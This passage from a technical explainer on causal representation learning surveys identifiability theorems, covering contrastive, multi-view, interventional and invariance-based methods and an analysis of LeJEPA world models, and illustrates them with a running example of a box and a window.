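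The 2020 experiments compared 6,000 weakly supervised models with 9,000 unsupervised ones on five datasets, including one of photographs of a real robot arm. The weakly supervised models consistently scored higher on disentanglement, and they remained competitive even when the researchers used labels to choose the best unsupervised models. Reconstruction loss on the pairs also helped predict which models would do well on later tasks, so selecting a model no longer required labels. Results were best when few factors changed, the case that the theorem's overlap condition tends to exclude.

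Telling a related method which factor had changed generally improved its results when only that factor had changed, but worsened them when others had changed too. The researchers built all the pairs by redrawing known factors, so the pairs had the structure that the methods assumed, whereas two photographs of a real room might differ slightly in every factor.

### What contrastive learning keeps and discards

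Developers often create the second view by cropping an image, flipping it or distorting its colours. Contrastive learning then trains an encoder to give two versions of the same image similar representations and different images dissimilar ones. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) examines what such an encoder recovers.

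They divide the factors into content, which the alterations never change, and style, which they can change. The factors need not be independent, and content may influence style. The encoder f maps each image to as many numbers between 0 and 1 as there are content factors, and training minimises

E‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖² − H(f(x)),

where x̃ is the altered image and H is entropy. The first term penalises any difference between the two representations. On its own, it would allow an encoder that gives every image the same output. The entropy term prevents this because entropy is highest when the outputs are spread evenly over the unit cube. Contrastive training with many dissimilar images approximates this objective.

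By the theorem, the best encoder recovers the content as a block. If its output depended on style anywhere, small changes of style there would make the two representations differ, and the first term would be nonzero. The output must therefore be a function of content alone, and spreading the output evenly forces that function to be invertible. The proof requires a smooth, invertible mixing function, and every style factor must have some chance of changing.

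The proof applies Darmois's construction to the content factors to show that an encoder can reach the optimum. This construction can mix the factors, so the objective can't separate them within the content block.

In simulations with five content and five style factors, the encoder's output predicted content with an R² of at least 0.98. The R² for style was 0.07 when all the factors were independent but 0.80 when content influenced style, because style could then be predicted from content. A high R² for a style factor therefore doesn't prove that the encoder failed to discard it. An encoder with too few output dimensions learned a mixture of the content factors, and one with too many used the spare capacity to encode some style.

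von Kügelgen and colleagues also trained encoders on rendered images of seven kinds of object. The table gives a linear classifier's score for the object's class and R² for the other factors. In the last row, the researchers changed the factors in the renderer instead of altering the finished image.

| How the views differ | Class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
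| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Positions and hues changed in the renderer | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

Colour distortion removed most information about hue, and crops alone removed position, as the theory predicts. But with small crops alone, the object's class was predicted no better than chance among seven classes, even though cropping doesn't change the class. The encoder seems to have relied on the background hue, an easy clue that two crops of one image share. Adding colour distortion removed that clue, and the class became perfectly predictable. Position also became more predictable, although crops were supposed to remove it. The researchers point out that altering pixels can produce images that the renderer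 could not and can change several factors together, both of which violate the theorem's assumptions.

The choice of alterations therefore determines what the encoder should discard. If the developer of our robot's encoder randomly crops images and enlarges the crops to full size, the box's apparent size changes between views. An encoder that ignored those changes could lose information about the distance to the box, which the robot needs. Von Kügelgen and colleagues advise similar caution in medical imaging.

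### Sensors that register different factors

*Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extends the content result to any number of sensors, each of which may register only some of the factors. For any set of two or more sensors, training the encoders to agree while keeping their outputs evenly spread recovers, as a block, the factors that all the sensors in the set register. The factors may influence one another, and each sensor may have its own mixing function.

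Suppose a scene has four factors: the box's distance, its sideways position, its temperature and the room's brightness. An ordinary camera registers distance, sideways position and brightness. A thermal camera registers distance, sideways position and temperature. A third camera is sensitive to both light and heat but moves along a rail to stay level with the box, so its images depend on distance, brightness and temperature but not on sideways position.

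| Sensors compared | Factors they share | What is recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and thermal | Distance, sideways position | The two as a block |
| Ordinary and rail | Distance, brightness | The two as a block |
| Thermal and rail | Distance, temperature | The two as a block |
| All three | Distance | Distance alone, up to an invertible rescaling |

Distance is the only factor that all three sensors measure, though none measures it alone. Yao and colleagues also prove that the overlap of any two recovered blocks is recoverable, so the first two rows would be enough to isolate distance.

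Separating the other factors requires more assumptions. If one recovered block contains another, the rest of the larger block is recoverable when it is independent of the smaller one. Sideways position is therefore recoverable if it is independent of distance. But in the room with the window, brightness depends on distance, so looking for a latent independent of distance would yield the noise term for brightness, not brightness itself. Adding a light meter on the wall would make brightness recoverable, because brightness is the only factor the meter shares with the ordinary camera.

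The number of sets of two or more sensors grows from four with three sensors to 1,013 with ten, so training new encoders for every set would soon become impractical. A second theorem instead uses one encoder per sensor, with selectors that pick out the latents shared by each set. In principle, this version doesn't require the number of shared latents in advance, because it favours solutions in which the sensors share as many latents as possible. Finding the best solution is difficult in practice, and the main experiment with images and text gave the method the correct indices of the shared latents.

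Yao and colleagues also compared their method with the 2020 averaging method on pairs of more complex images. Their method scored 0.42 for disentanglement on one dataset and 0.30 on the other, while the averaging method scored 0.11 and 0.09. They suggest that their method did better because it doesn't have to reconstruct the images. All four scores are far from the maximum of 1, even though theory guarantees recovery for both methods.

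The guarantee requires each sensor to determine all of its own factors exactly, so the table changes whenever something hides the box from the ordinary camera.

### Before and after an intervention

The averaging method of 2020 assumes independent factors, so it can't properly describe the room with the window, where moving the box also changes the brightness. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) allows any causal graph without cycles. Each pair shows a scene before and after an intervention on at most one variable, and the learner doesn't know which one. All the noise terms stay the same except the one for the variable that the intervention sets.

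In the window example, where brightness is z₂ := −0.8z₁ + 0.6u₂, moving the box one unit further away lowers brightness by 0.8, because u₂, which includes the clouds outside, stays the same. Once the latents are known, this one counterfactual pair is enough to determine the strength of the influence. Two unrelated scenes would also differ in u₂, so estimating the same effect would require averaging over many scenes.

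They also rule out the rival model, which has the noise terms u₁ and u₂ as latents and no arrows. Suppose somebody covers the window and sets the brightness to 0.5. In the rival model, the second latent becomes (0.5 + 0.8z₁)/0.6, which depends on where the box stands: it is 2.17 if z₁ = 1 and −0.5 if z₁ = −1. The rival does not fit, because a perfect intervention in a model without arrows should give the second latent a new value that is independent of the first.

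Under the theorem, the variables and their causal graph can be recovered up to the order of the variables and an invertible rescaling of each. The result requires that the variables are real numbers, that the interventions are perfect and random, and that every variable is sometimes the target. The mixing function and the relation between each variable and its own noise term must both be smooth and invertible.

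In the proof, interventions on different variables produce pairs that lie on different surfaces in the space of before-and-after states. Any alternative model that fits the data must match these surfaces one to one, so it must group the pairs by target in the same way. After a perfect intervention, the target's new value is independent of the earlier state, and the same must hold for the corresponding latent in the alternative model. A smooth map between two distributions on a line can preserve probabilities in only two ways, one increasing and one decreasing. The map can't change gradually from one to the other as the other variables change, so the alternative model's latent must depend on the target alone.

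Identifiability can fail if the variables aren't real-valued or the interventions aren't perfect. Suppose a variable is an angle, such as the direction of a lamp, and the intervention picks a direction uniformly at random. Turning the angle by an amount that depends on another variable then preserves its distribution. The intervention is imperfect if the window stays uncovered, because brightness still depends on distance. A model that replaces brightness with brightness plus distance, both before and after the intervention, could then fit equally well.

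To test the theory, Brehmer and colleagues built a VAE that represents the causal graph implicitly, because training a model to learn the variables and an explicit graph together often got stuck on a wrong graph. On simulated images of a robot arm and lights that affect one another, the VAE scored 0.97 for disentanglement and found the correct graph. A similar model that assumed independent factors scored 0.34. In separate tests on synthetic data, the method worked reliably with up to about ten variables. It had difficulty when the lights could only be on or off, which violates the assumption that variables are real-valued.

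A simulator can produce these pairs easily by keeping its random numbers fixed and changing one variable. Outside a simulator, nobody can replay a scene under the same random conditions, such as cloud cover. Two video frames taken just before and after somebody moves the box come close, but people and lights may also change between frames, and some effects take longer to appear. Brehmer and colleagues call their setting "far from practical" and consider its need for perfect interventions the largest mismatch with real systems. Some variables are also impossible or unsafe to change. *Causal Triplet* (Liu, Alahi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark in which only some properties of objects could be changed, and the methods of the time struggled to recover the latent structure.

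A developer can instead edit an image to imitate an intervention. *CI-JEPA* (2026) uses counterfactual images to train a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a model that learns to predict representations rather than pixels. The same encoder processes the original and counterfactual images. An additional loss measures how accurately the model predicts the change in representation. The predictor also receives information about the transformation, which the learner in Brehmer and colleagues' theorem does not have. But an edited image is a true counterfactual only if it includes the consequences of the change. An edit that moves the box away from the camera without darkening the room would teach the model that distance has no effect on brightness.

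## What do interventions make recoverable?

An experimenter who cannot replay a scene can still photograph a room many times, change something, and photograph it many times again. The photographs in the two sets are not paired, so a learner can compare only the two distributions of images. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call each such dataset an environment. They assume that the mixing function g is the same in every environment and that the environments differ only through interventions on the latent variables.

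### The variables and the graph are both unknown

In the room with the window, distance is z₁ := u₁ and brightness is z₂ := −0.8z₁ + 0.6u₂, where we now take u₁ and u₂ to be standard Gaussians. If we could observe both variables, placing the box at random would reveal the direction of the causal arrow. This test fails when the variables are latent, because we would have to measure brightness with an encoder, and a different encoder could give a different answer.

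One such encoder outputs the noise terms z₁ and w, where w = (z₂ + 0.8z₁)/0.6 = u₂. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call this the "spurious ICA solution", because nonlinear ICA is designed to find independent latents. Placing the box at random does not rule it out, because doing so changes the distribution of z₁ but not that of w.

In *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) prove that if one latent variable is never the target of an intervention, then in the worst case a model with different causal relations among the latents gives the same variances and covariances. In their example, Z₂ = ε₂ and Z₁ = −Z₂ + ε₁, where the noise terms are independent with variance 1, and two sensors measure −2Z₁ + 2Z₂ and 2Z₁ − Z₂. The measurements have variances of 20 and 13 and a covariance of −16. An intervention that cuts the variance of Z₂ to a quarter changes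 these to 8, 6.25 and −7. All six numbers are the same if Z₁ = ε₁, so that the latents are independent, and the sensors measure −2Z₁ + 4Z₂ and 2Z₁ − 3Z₂. These numbers therefore can't be used to determine whether Z₂ affects Z₁.

An experimenter therefore has to intervene on brightness as well. As with paired images, covering the window and setting the lamp at random makes w depend on distance, and a graph without arrows can't explain that dependence.

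### The proof for two variables

The mixing function allows many alternatives besides the noise terms. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that three environments can rule out every alternative: the room as it is, the room with the box placed at random, and the room with the window covered and the lamp on a random setting.

Take any model that fits all three environments, with latents ẑ₁ and ẑ₂. Let ψ be the map from these latents to the true factors, so that z₁ = ψ₁(ẑ₁, ẑ₂) and z₂ = ψ₂(ẑ₁, ẑ₂). We want to show that each true factor depends on only one learned latent. We write p for the densities of the true factors and q for those of the learned latents, and we mark the densities that an intervention introduces with a tilde. Suppose for now that the learned model assigns each intervention to the right variable. The change-of-variables formula then gives one equation per environment.

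Room as it is: q₁(ẑ₁) q₂(ẑ₂ | ẑ₁) = p₁(ψ₁) p₂(ψ₂ | ψ₁) |det J|

Box at random: q̃₁(ẑ₁) q₂(ẑ₂ | ẑ₁) = p̃₁(ψ₁) p₂(ψ₂ | ψ₁) |det J|

Lamp at random: q₁(ẑ₁) q̃₂(ẑ₂) = p₁(ψ₁) p̃₂(ψ₂) |det J|

Here J is the Jacobian of ψ. Dividing the second equation by the first cancels the Jacobian and both densities for brightness:

q̃₁(ẑ₁)/q₁(ẑ₁) = p̃₁(ψ₁)/p₁(ψ₁).

The left-hand side does not contain ẑ₂, so its derivative with respect to ẑ₂ is zero. By the chain rule,

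0 = (p̃₁/p₁)′(ψ₁) · ∂ψ₁/∂ẑ₂.

The theorem assumes that the slope of the ratio p̃₁/p₁ is never zero. The cross-derivative ∂ψ₁/∂ẑ₂ must therefore be zero everywhere, so the true distance depends only on ẑ₁.

The determinant of J is now just the product of ∂ψ₁/∂ẑ₁ and ∂ψ₂/∂ẑ₂. The first of these accounts for the difference between q₁ and p₁, so the third equation reduces to

q̃₂(ẑ₂) = p̃₂(ψ₂) |∂ψ₂/∂ẑ₂|.

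So for every fixed value of ẑ₁, ψ₂ maps the same distribution on a line to the same target distribution. As in the proof by Brehmer and colleagues, such a map can't change as ẑ₁ varies, so brightness depends only on ẑ₂.

The graph follows if we assume faithfulness, meaning that influences in the graph never cancel out and leave two connected variables independent. If the learned model had no arrow, its latents would be independent without any intervention in the room, and so would distance and brightness.

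The last step for brightness assumes a perfect intervention. After a soft intervention, both densities in the final equation could still depend on distance, so ψ₂ could vary with ẑ₁.

### A shift in the mean

Suppose that the person who places the box at random puts it one standard deviation further away on average, with the same Gaussian spread as before. The density ratio is then

p̃₁(z₁)/p₁(z₁) = exp(z₁ − 1/2),

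which rises with distance everywhere, so its slope is never zero. There is a simple way to see why this helps. The ratio is also how much more common a given image is in the second environment than in the first, which a learner with unlimited data could work out from the images alone. Because it rises with distance and does not depend on brightness, it ranks all the images by distance.

If the person instead doubles the spread and keeps the mean, the ratio is exp(3z₁²/8)/2. Its slope is zero at the average distance, so the theorem's condition fails as stated. This step of the proof would still work with a single such point, because the cross-derivative is continuous. But if the old and new densities were proportional over a range of distances, the ratio would be flat there, and the step would not work for scenes in that range.

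### When nobody knows the targets

The proof so far assumes that the learned model matches each intervention to the right variable. The dataset with no intervention is labeled as such, but the other two may have no label to show which came from moving the box. A rival model could then swap them, treating the lamp intervention as one on its cause, ẑ₁, and the box intervention as one on its effect, ẑ₂.

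To see what this would require, consider the ratio

r = p̃₂(z₂)/p₂(z₂ | z₁),

which compares how likely a scene's brightness is under the lamp and under daylight with the box where it stands. In the rival model, r depends on ẑ₁ alone. The rival also holds that moving the box affects only ẑ₂, so the distribution of ẑ₁ must stay the same when somebody moves the box. The distribution of r must then stay the same too. Von Kügelgen and colleagues exclude this with a genericity condition: for some continuous function φ, the average of φ(r) must differ between the room as it is and the room with the box placed at random.

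The condition holds in our example if the lamp's settings follow a standard Gaussian. The average of log r is then −0.51 in the room as it is and −0.83 after the box moves one standard deviation further away on average. The average of r itself equals 1 in both environments, so it can't distinguish them. The condition fails if the lamp's settings average exactly −0.4, halfway between the average brightness in these two environments. By symmetry, r then has the same distribution in both, and the theorem gives no guarantee. Von Kügelgen and colleagues argue that such coincidences should not arise unless somebody tunes the interventions to the mechanisms. This seems reasonable for a lamp and a box, but the learner can't verify it without knowing the true factors.

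They also tested the theorem on 50 simulated systems with two linear Gaussian latents. For each system, they trained one normalising flow (an invertible network whose likelihood can be computed exactly) per choice of graph and intervention targets. In most cases, the correct choice gave the highest likelihood on new data, and only the correct models reached an MCC close to 1.

### More than two variables

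With n variables, there are n! − 1 wrong ways to match the interventions to the variables, which is five for three variables and more than 3.6 million for ten. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conjecture that one perfect intervention per variable is still enough for identifiability under suitable genericity conditions, but their proof requires two per variable.

In the room, we might cover the window and set the lamp randomly around a dim level one week and a bright level the next. The other variables' densities are the same in both weeks, so they cancel in the ratio, which depends only on brightness. Any model that fits must attribute both weeks' interventions to a single latent. Differentiating the ratio, as before, shows that brightness is a function of that latent. Repeating this for every variable recovers them all up to order and an invertible rescaling of each, and faithfulness again gives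 the graph. This version doesn't need images of the room without interventions.

The two distributions in each pair must differ everywhere, in the sense that their ratio always rises or always falls. If the two distributions in a pair coincided over some range for two variables, an encoder could mix those variables within that region without changing any of the datasets.

The learner must also know which environments form a pair, though not which variable the pair targets. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) points out that leaving the target unknown weakens the assumption less than it seems to. If every intervention targets one variable, knowing which interventions share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets, up to the order of the variables.

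*General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) removed the need to know which pairs of interventions target the same variable. In *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (2024), Varici, Acartürk and colleagues prove the result without assuming faithfulness, if observational data are also available. Their algorithm uses the score, which is the gradient of the log-density. Between two perfect interventions on the same variable, the score of the true factors changes in only one coordinate, while the score of a representation that mixes factors usually changes in several. The algorithm therefore looks for the encoder that gives the fewest changes. The 2023 paper identifies estimating these score differences accurately as the main bottleneck in practice.

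### Stronger assumptions, fewer interventions

Other theorems need only one intervention per variable because they restrict the latent model or the mixing function. Squires and colleagues assume both are linear and compare the inverse covariance matrix of the observations before and after each intervention. The difference has rank one if the intervened variable has no causes in the graph and rank two otherwise, so the learner can find the variables at the top of the graph and work downwards.

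Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, keep the linear Gaussian latents but allow any smooth, injective mixing. The difference between the images' log-densities in two environments is then a quadratic function of the latents, because the Jacobian terms cancel, as they do in time-contrastive learning. Any two models that fit must give the same differences, so their latents must be related by a linear map. The argument for linear mixing then completes the proof. The theorem covers the window example even when the lamp's settings average −0.4, but it rules out only alternative models whose latents are also linear and Gaussian.

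*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) makes no assumption about the graph or the shape of the latent distribution, but requires the mixing function to be a polynomial. Suppose there is one factor, z, and the sensor readings are polynomials of degree two in z. If the learned decoder has the same form, the learned factor ẑ and its square ẑ² are both polynomials in z of degree at most two. If ẑ had degree two, ẑ² would have degree four, so ẑ must be linear in z. With several factors, the same reasoning gives linear identifiability.

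A do-intervention holds a variable at a constant value. If the lamp stays at one setting while the box moves, the learner looks for a latent that stays constant in that dataset. A latent of the form az₁ + bz₂, where z₁ is the box's position and z₂ is the lamp's brightness, can be constant only if a = 0, so it must measure brightness alone. For mixing functions that are not polynomials, one constant value per variable is not enough, but interventions at many different values can recover each factor approximately.

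*Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes linear mixing and sufficiently nonlinear influences among the latents. A single intervention changes the score only in the coordinates of its target and the target's direct causes. Like the later algorithm, the method searches for the unmixing under which the fewest score coordinates change.

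### Interventions with several targets

All these results assume that each intervention has one target. But a drug or a genetic edit often affects other variables too, and nobody may know which. In *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions*, Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024) prove that recovery is still possible when the mixing is linear. If we write each environment's targets as a list of zeros and ones, their result requires as many linearly independent lists as there are variables.

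With three variables, it is enough to intervene on variables 1 and 2 in one environment, 1 and 3 in another, and 2 and 3 in a third. The change in the score in each environment is the sum of the changes from its two interventions, so adding the first two environments' changes and subtracting the third's leaves twice the change from intervening on variable 1 alone. Because the targets are unknown, the learning algorithm has to search for combinations that isolate a variable in this way. The theorem also requires that an intervention change a given variable in the same way in every environment that targets it. A drug whose effect on one gene depended on which other genes it affected would violate this.

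Intervening on several variables at once can also reduce the number of environments needed. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) studies linear latents and linear mixing, with interventions that hold all their targets constant. For any two variables, one environment must target the first but not the second, and another must target the second but not the first. Six interventional environments are enough for 20 variables if each variable is targeted in a different set of three. With one target per environment, 20 variables would need 20 environments. The number required grows only logarithmically with the number of variables. The paper also gives error bounds for finite samples, which most work in this area lacks. Its method also requires data at two noise levels, with a different ratio between the levels for each variable.

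The table compares the main results. Unless it states otherwise, they require observational data and one intervention on each latent variable.

| Result | Latent variables | Mixing | Recovered from perfect interventions | Recovered from soft interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | Graph; factors up to order and scale | Which variables are ancestors of which |
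| Ahuja and colleagues | Any | Polynomial | Factors up to order, scale and shift if the targets are held constant; otherwise blocks, up to a linear map | Blocks, up to a linear map, if the target's range no longer depends on its ancestors |
| Varici and colleagues, 2023 | Sufficiently nonlinear | Linear | Graph; factors up to order and scale | Graph; factors mixed with some of their causes |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear Gaussian | Any smooth, injective map | Graph; factors up to order and scale | Which variables are ancestors of which |
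| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Any | Any smooth, invertible map | Graph; factors up to order and an invertible rescaling (two paired interventions per variable if there are more than two variables) | No guarantee |
| Varici and colleagues, 2024, several unknown targets | Additive noise for perfect interventions, any for soft | Linear | Graph; factors up to order and scale | Ancestors; factors mixed with their ancestors |

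### Why soft interventions recover less

Suppose somebody draws a thin curtain instead of covering the window, which halves the box's effect on brightness, so that z₂ := −0.4z₁ + 0.6u₂. The latent v = z₂ + 0.4z₁ equals −0.4z₁ + 0.6u₂ without the curtain and 0.6u₂ with it, so the curtain removes v's dependence on distance. A model with latents z₁ and v therefore fits all the data, and in this model the curtain is a perfect intervention on v. Adding almost any other multiple of distance to brightness also gives a model that fits, with the curtain as a soft intervention.

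A developer who wrongly assumed that the curtain was a perfect intervention would get v as the unique answer. No test on those datasets could reveal the mistake, because a perfect intervention on v would have produced exactly the same data.

With more variables, soft interventions can leave the graph ambiguous too. For example, distance z₁ might affect the room's brightness, which in turn affects the speed z₃ of a solar-powered fan. If all the influences are linear, a rival model can replace z₃ with z₃ + z₁, which adds a direct arrow from distance to the fan. Soft interventions don't rule out this model, because they show that distance affects the fan but not whether it does so only through brightness. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal, 2024) proves that for linear models with non-Gaussian noise, no number of soft interventions is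 enough to identify all the parameters.

Nonlinear influences help because no linear mixture of the latents can hide the effect of an intervention. In the 2023 result by Varici and colleagues, soft interventions recover the whole graph, and each variable is mixed only with its "surrounding" causes, the direct causes that also directly affect everything the variable affects. Once the fan is in the room, distance is not a surrounding cause of brightness, because distance doesn't directly affect the fan. A model that replaced brightness with brightness plus distance would need an extra arrow from distance to the fan. The fan affects nothing else, so a model can still add brightness to the fan's speed without an extra arrow.

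Ng and colleagues obtain the same kind of recovery for any smooth, invertible mixing, with soft interventions on several unknown targets at once. They assume that each variable is a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise. If a variable affects no others, the second derivative of the log-density with respect to it is constant, so certain third derivatives are zero. These are usually nonzero for a variable that affects others nonlinearly, so the learner can find a variable at the bottom of the graph and then work upwards. However, the environments must vary a great deal. The condition requires eight environments for just two variables with an arrow between them, and it fails in our window example because the influence is linear.

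These results matter in practice because many interventions are soft. Ng and colleagues give the example of RNA interference, which modifies how a gene behaves without fully removing other genes' influence on it. Varici and colleagues note in their longer 2024 paper that when an experimenter sets one joint of a robot arm at random, the angles available to that joint may still depend on the other joints.

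### Which causal quantities survive

Even with perfect interventions, the order and scale of the recovered variables remain arbitrary. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that further interventions can't remove this ambiguity, because for any intervention on the true variables, an intervention on the rescaled variables with the same number of targets produces the same images.

The exact size of an effect therefore can't be recovered. In the window example, moving the box one unit further away lowers brightness by 0.8. If the learned latent for distance is 2z₁, the same effect becomes 0.4 per unit of the latent, and if it is −z₁, the effect changes sign. If the latent for brightness is z₂³, the effect per unit is no longer constant.

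The strength of an influence can still be recovered if we measure it in terms of information. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use a definition by Janzing and co-workers, in which we cut an arrow and give the effect an independent random copy of the cause instead. The strength is the KL divergence between the original distribution and the resulting one. Stretching each variable separately doesn't change a KL divergence, so every equivalent model gives the same value. For the arrow from distance to brightness, the strength is 0.51 nats, whether the latents are z₁ and z₂ or 2z₁ and z₂³.

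This number measures the influence in a particular environment. If the box moved only a tenth as much, the strength would fall to about 0.009 nats, although moving it one unit would still lower brightness by 0.8. The strength also depends on recovering each variable separately. If the curtain were the only intervention on brightness, a model with latents z₁ and v would give a strength of 0.18 nats instead of 0.51.

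### Does recovering the variables require causality?

Many of these proofs compare datasets in which something stays the same. Covering the window changes brightness but does not change the distribution of distance, so a learner can look for a latent whose distribution is the same in both datasets. Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, argue that this kind of invariance, rather than causality itself, makes the variables recoverable.

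The framework of Yao and colleagues assumes that certain datasets or views are known to share an invariant property of some subset of the latents. In paired views, this property is the value of each shared factor. In interventional data, it can be the distribution of the variables that the intervention target does not affect, and in video it can be the way some factors depend on the previous frame. The main theorem shows that each invariant subset can be recovered as a block if the encoder preserves the invariance and retains all the information about the subset. Yao and colleagues derive 30 earlier identifiability results as special cases, but note that their framework does not directly include the proofs that build on nonlinear ICA with auxiliary variables.

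The theorem also requires that the invariance breaks whenever a latent depends on anything outside the subset. This assumption would fail if the lamp's random settings had the same distribution as the brightness under daylight. Brightness would then look invariant too, and a learner could mistake it for distance. Variables outside the invariant subsets generally cannot be recovered unless they are independent of the invariant ones.

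To test whether causality matters, Yao and colleagues simulated three variables in a chain, z₁ → z₂ → z₃, and applied what they call a "nintervention" to the middle one. They replaced z₂ with an independent random value but let z₃ respond to the old value. No intervention on the causal model does this. A real intervention on z₂ would also have changed z₃, leaving only z₁ invariant, whereas the nintervention leaves the joint distribution of z₁ and z₃ unchanged. A method designed for interventional data recovered z₁ and z₃ as a block, with R² values of 0.86 and 0.87, compared with 0.07 for z₂. The test was small and used simulated data, but it shows that the method did not need a valid intervention.

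Known invariances can also be useful without a proof that the factors are right. Yao and colleagues trained a classifier to detect grooming in videos of ants so that they could estimate how a chemical affected the ants. Penalizing differences in the classifier's error rates across videos reduced the average bias of the estimated effect from 100% to 20% of the true effect at one setting of the penalty. The method used labelled frames, so it did not test unsupervised recovery.

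Recovering the graph does require causal assumptions, such as valid interventions, even when identifying a latent does not. The proof of the do-intervention theorem by Ahuja and colleagues also works if we leave the lamp alone and select images with the same brightness from the original dataset, because the brightness latent must still be constant in that subset. But in scenes that are one standard deviation darker than usual, the box stands 0.8 standard deviations further away on average, because a distant box blocks more daylight. If we instead cover the window and use the lamp to set the same brightness, the average distance doesn't change. We can identify the brightness latent from either dataset, but treating the selected images as the result of an intervention would wrongly suggest that dimming the room moves the box.

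## What has been proved about the latent states of world models?

Developers can rarely intervene on every latent variable of an environment, so they usually train a world model on recordings of whatever happened and score it on how well its representation of one frame predicts its representation of another. In 2026, researchers proved how much of the true state this training recovers in a simplified world with only Gaussian factors. They also worked out what else a developer needs in order to learn the effects of actions or separate the individual factors.

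### The LeJEPA objective in a Gaussian world

LeJEPA, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025, trains an encoder on pairs of related views, such as two nearby video frames. The alignment part of its objective pulls the latents of the two views together. An encoder could satisfy this by giving every image the same output, so a second part, SIGReg, pushes the latents towards independent standard Gaussians. It projects them onto random directions and penalises any difference between each projection's distribution and a Gaussian.

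In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt and colleagues assume that the N true factors are independent standard Gaussians and that each changes between frames according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh standard Gaussian noise. The correlation ρ lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for every factor. A rotation leaves such a process unchanged, so recovery up to a rotation is the most that this objective can deliver.

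The mixing function g can have any shape as long as some encoder f can undo it. Training looks for the map h = f∘g that minimises

E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖²

while keeping h(z) standard Gaussian. Because every latent then has variance one, the loss equals

2N − 2 · (E[h₁(z′)h₁(z)] + … + E[h_N(z′)h_N(z)]).

The best encoder is therefore the one whose latents correlate most strongly with their own values in the next frame.

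### Why nonlinear latents do worse

To compare linear and nonlinear latents, the proof expresses each latent as a constant plus a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials, which is possible for any function with finite variance. For a single factor z, the first three polynomials are z, (z² − 1)/√2 and (z³ − 3z)/√6. Under a standard Gaussian, the polynomials all have variance one and are uncorrelated with one another. With several factors, the sum also includes products such as z₁z₂, which has degree two.

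The higher the degree of a term, the faster it fades from one frame to the next. Averaging over the noise gives

E[z′ | z] = ρz, but E[z′² − 1 | z] = ρ²z² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(z² − 1).

In general, a term of degree d keeps only a fraction ρ^d of its value, and terms of different degrees don't correlate across frames. If w_d is the share of a latent's variance at degree d, the latent's correlation with its next value is

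w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ.

The two sides are equal only if w₁ = 1, meaning the latent is linear. Suppose ρ = 0.9, a tenth of a latent's variance is quadratic, and the rest is linear. Its correlation is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.891, slightly below the 0.9 of a linear latent.

At the optimum, then, h(z) = Qz for some matrix Q, which must be a rotation or reflection because the latents are uncorrelated and have variance one. Since Qz follows the same equation over time as z, the model also recovers how the state changes when nobody acts on it.

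This rules out the swirl, which rotates each scene more the farther it is from the average scene. The swirl's latents are exactly Gaussian, so SIGReg alone would not penalize it, but it is nonlinear and its latents correlate less from frame to frame. A plain rotation of distance and brightness satisfies both parts of the objective.

Klindt and colleagues checked their proofs in the proof assistant Lean, taking some standard results as given. They relate the argument to slow feature analysis, an older method that looks for the functions of a signal that vary most slowly. Sprekeler and co-workers showed in 2014 that a version of this method can recover individual factors if they change at different rates. However, this version extracts the factors one at a time, and errors build up.

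LeJEPA learns all its latents at once, which can fail when they change at different rates. If distance has ρ = 0.99 and brightness has ρ = 0.9, the square of distance has a correlation of 0.99² ≈ 0.98, higher than brightness. An encoder with two latents that only had to keep them uncorrelated would do best to output distance and its square, and drop brightness. Klindt and colleagues saw this substitution in experiments. The smallest ρ must exceed the square of the largest to prevent it.

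### What is special about the Gaussian

A second theorem covers worlds with independent factors, a distribution that stays the same over time, and additive noise on each factor. In such a world, if every optimal encoder with uncorrelated, unit-variance latents is linear, the factors must be Gaussian.

The reason is easiest to see when a factor moves in tiny steps with noise of constant strength K. Let p be the factor's long-run density. A function φ(z) then changes at an average rate of

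K · [φ″(z) + (log p)′(z) · φ′(z)].

For the slowest-changing function, this rate is −λφ(z), with the smallest possible positive λ. A linear encoder is optimal only if that function is z itself (taking the mean to be zero), and so

K · (log p)′(z) = −λz.

Integrating gives log p(z) = −λz²/(2K) plus a constant, so p(z) is Gaussian. For other distributions, the slowest function is curved, but it either always rises or always falls as the factor increases.

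In linear ICA, by contrast, Gaussian factors are the one case that fails. The two results are compatible because LeJEPA uses the Gaussian shape to remove the nonlinear part of the mixing but cannot remove the rotation. The uniqueness result also depends on the constraint on the learned latents. An alternative proof in the paper's appendix works for any distribution of factors if the learned latents must have that same distribution. It assumes very small steps and a smooth, invertible h. The optimal h is then a rigid motion that preserves the distribution, and if the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, it can only reorder, flip or shift them. A developer who somehow knew the exact distribution of non-Gaussian factors could therefore recover more than LeJEPA does in a Gaussian world.

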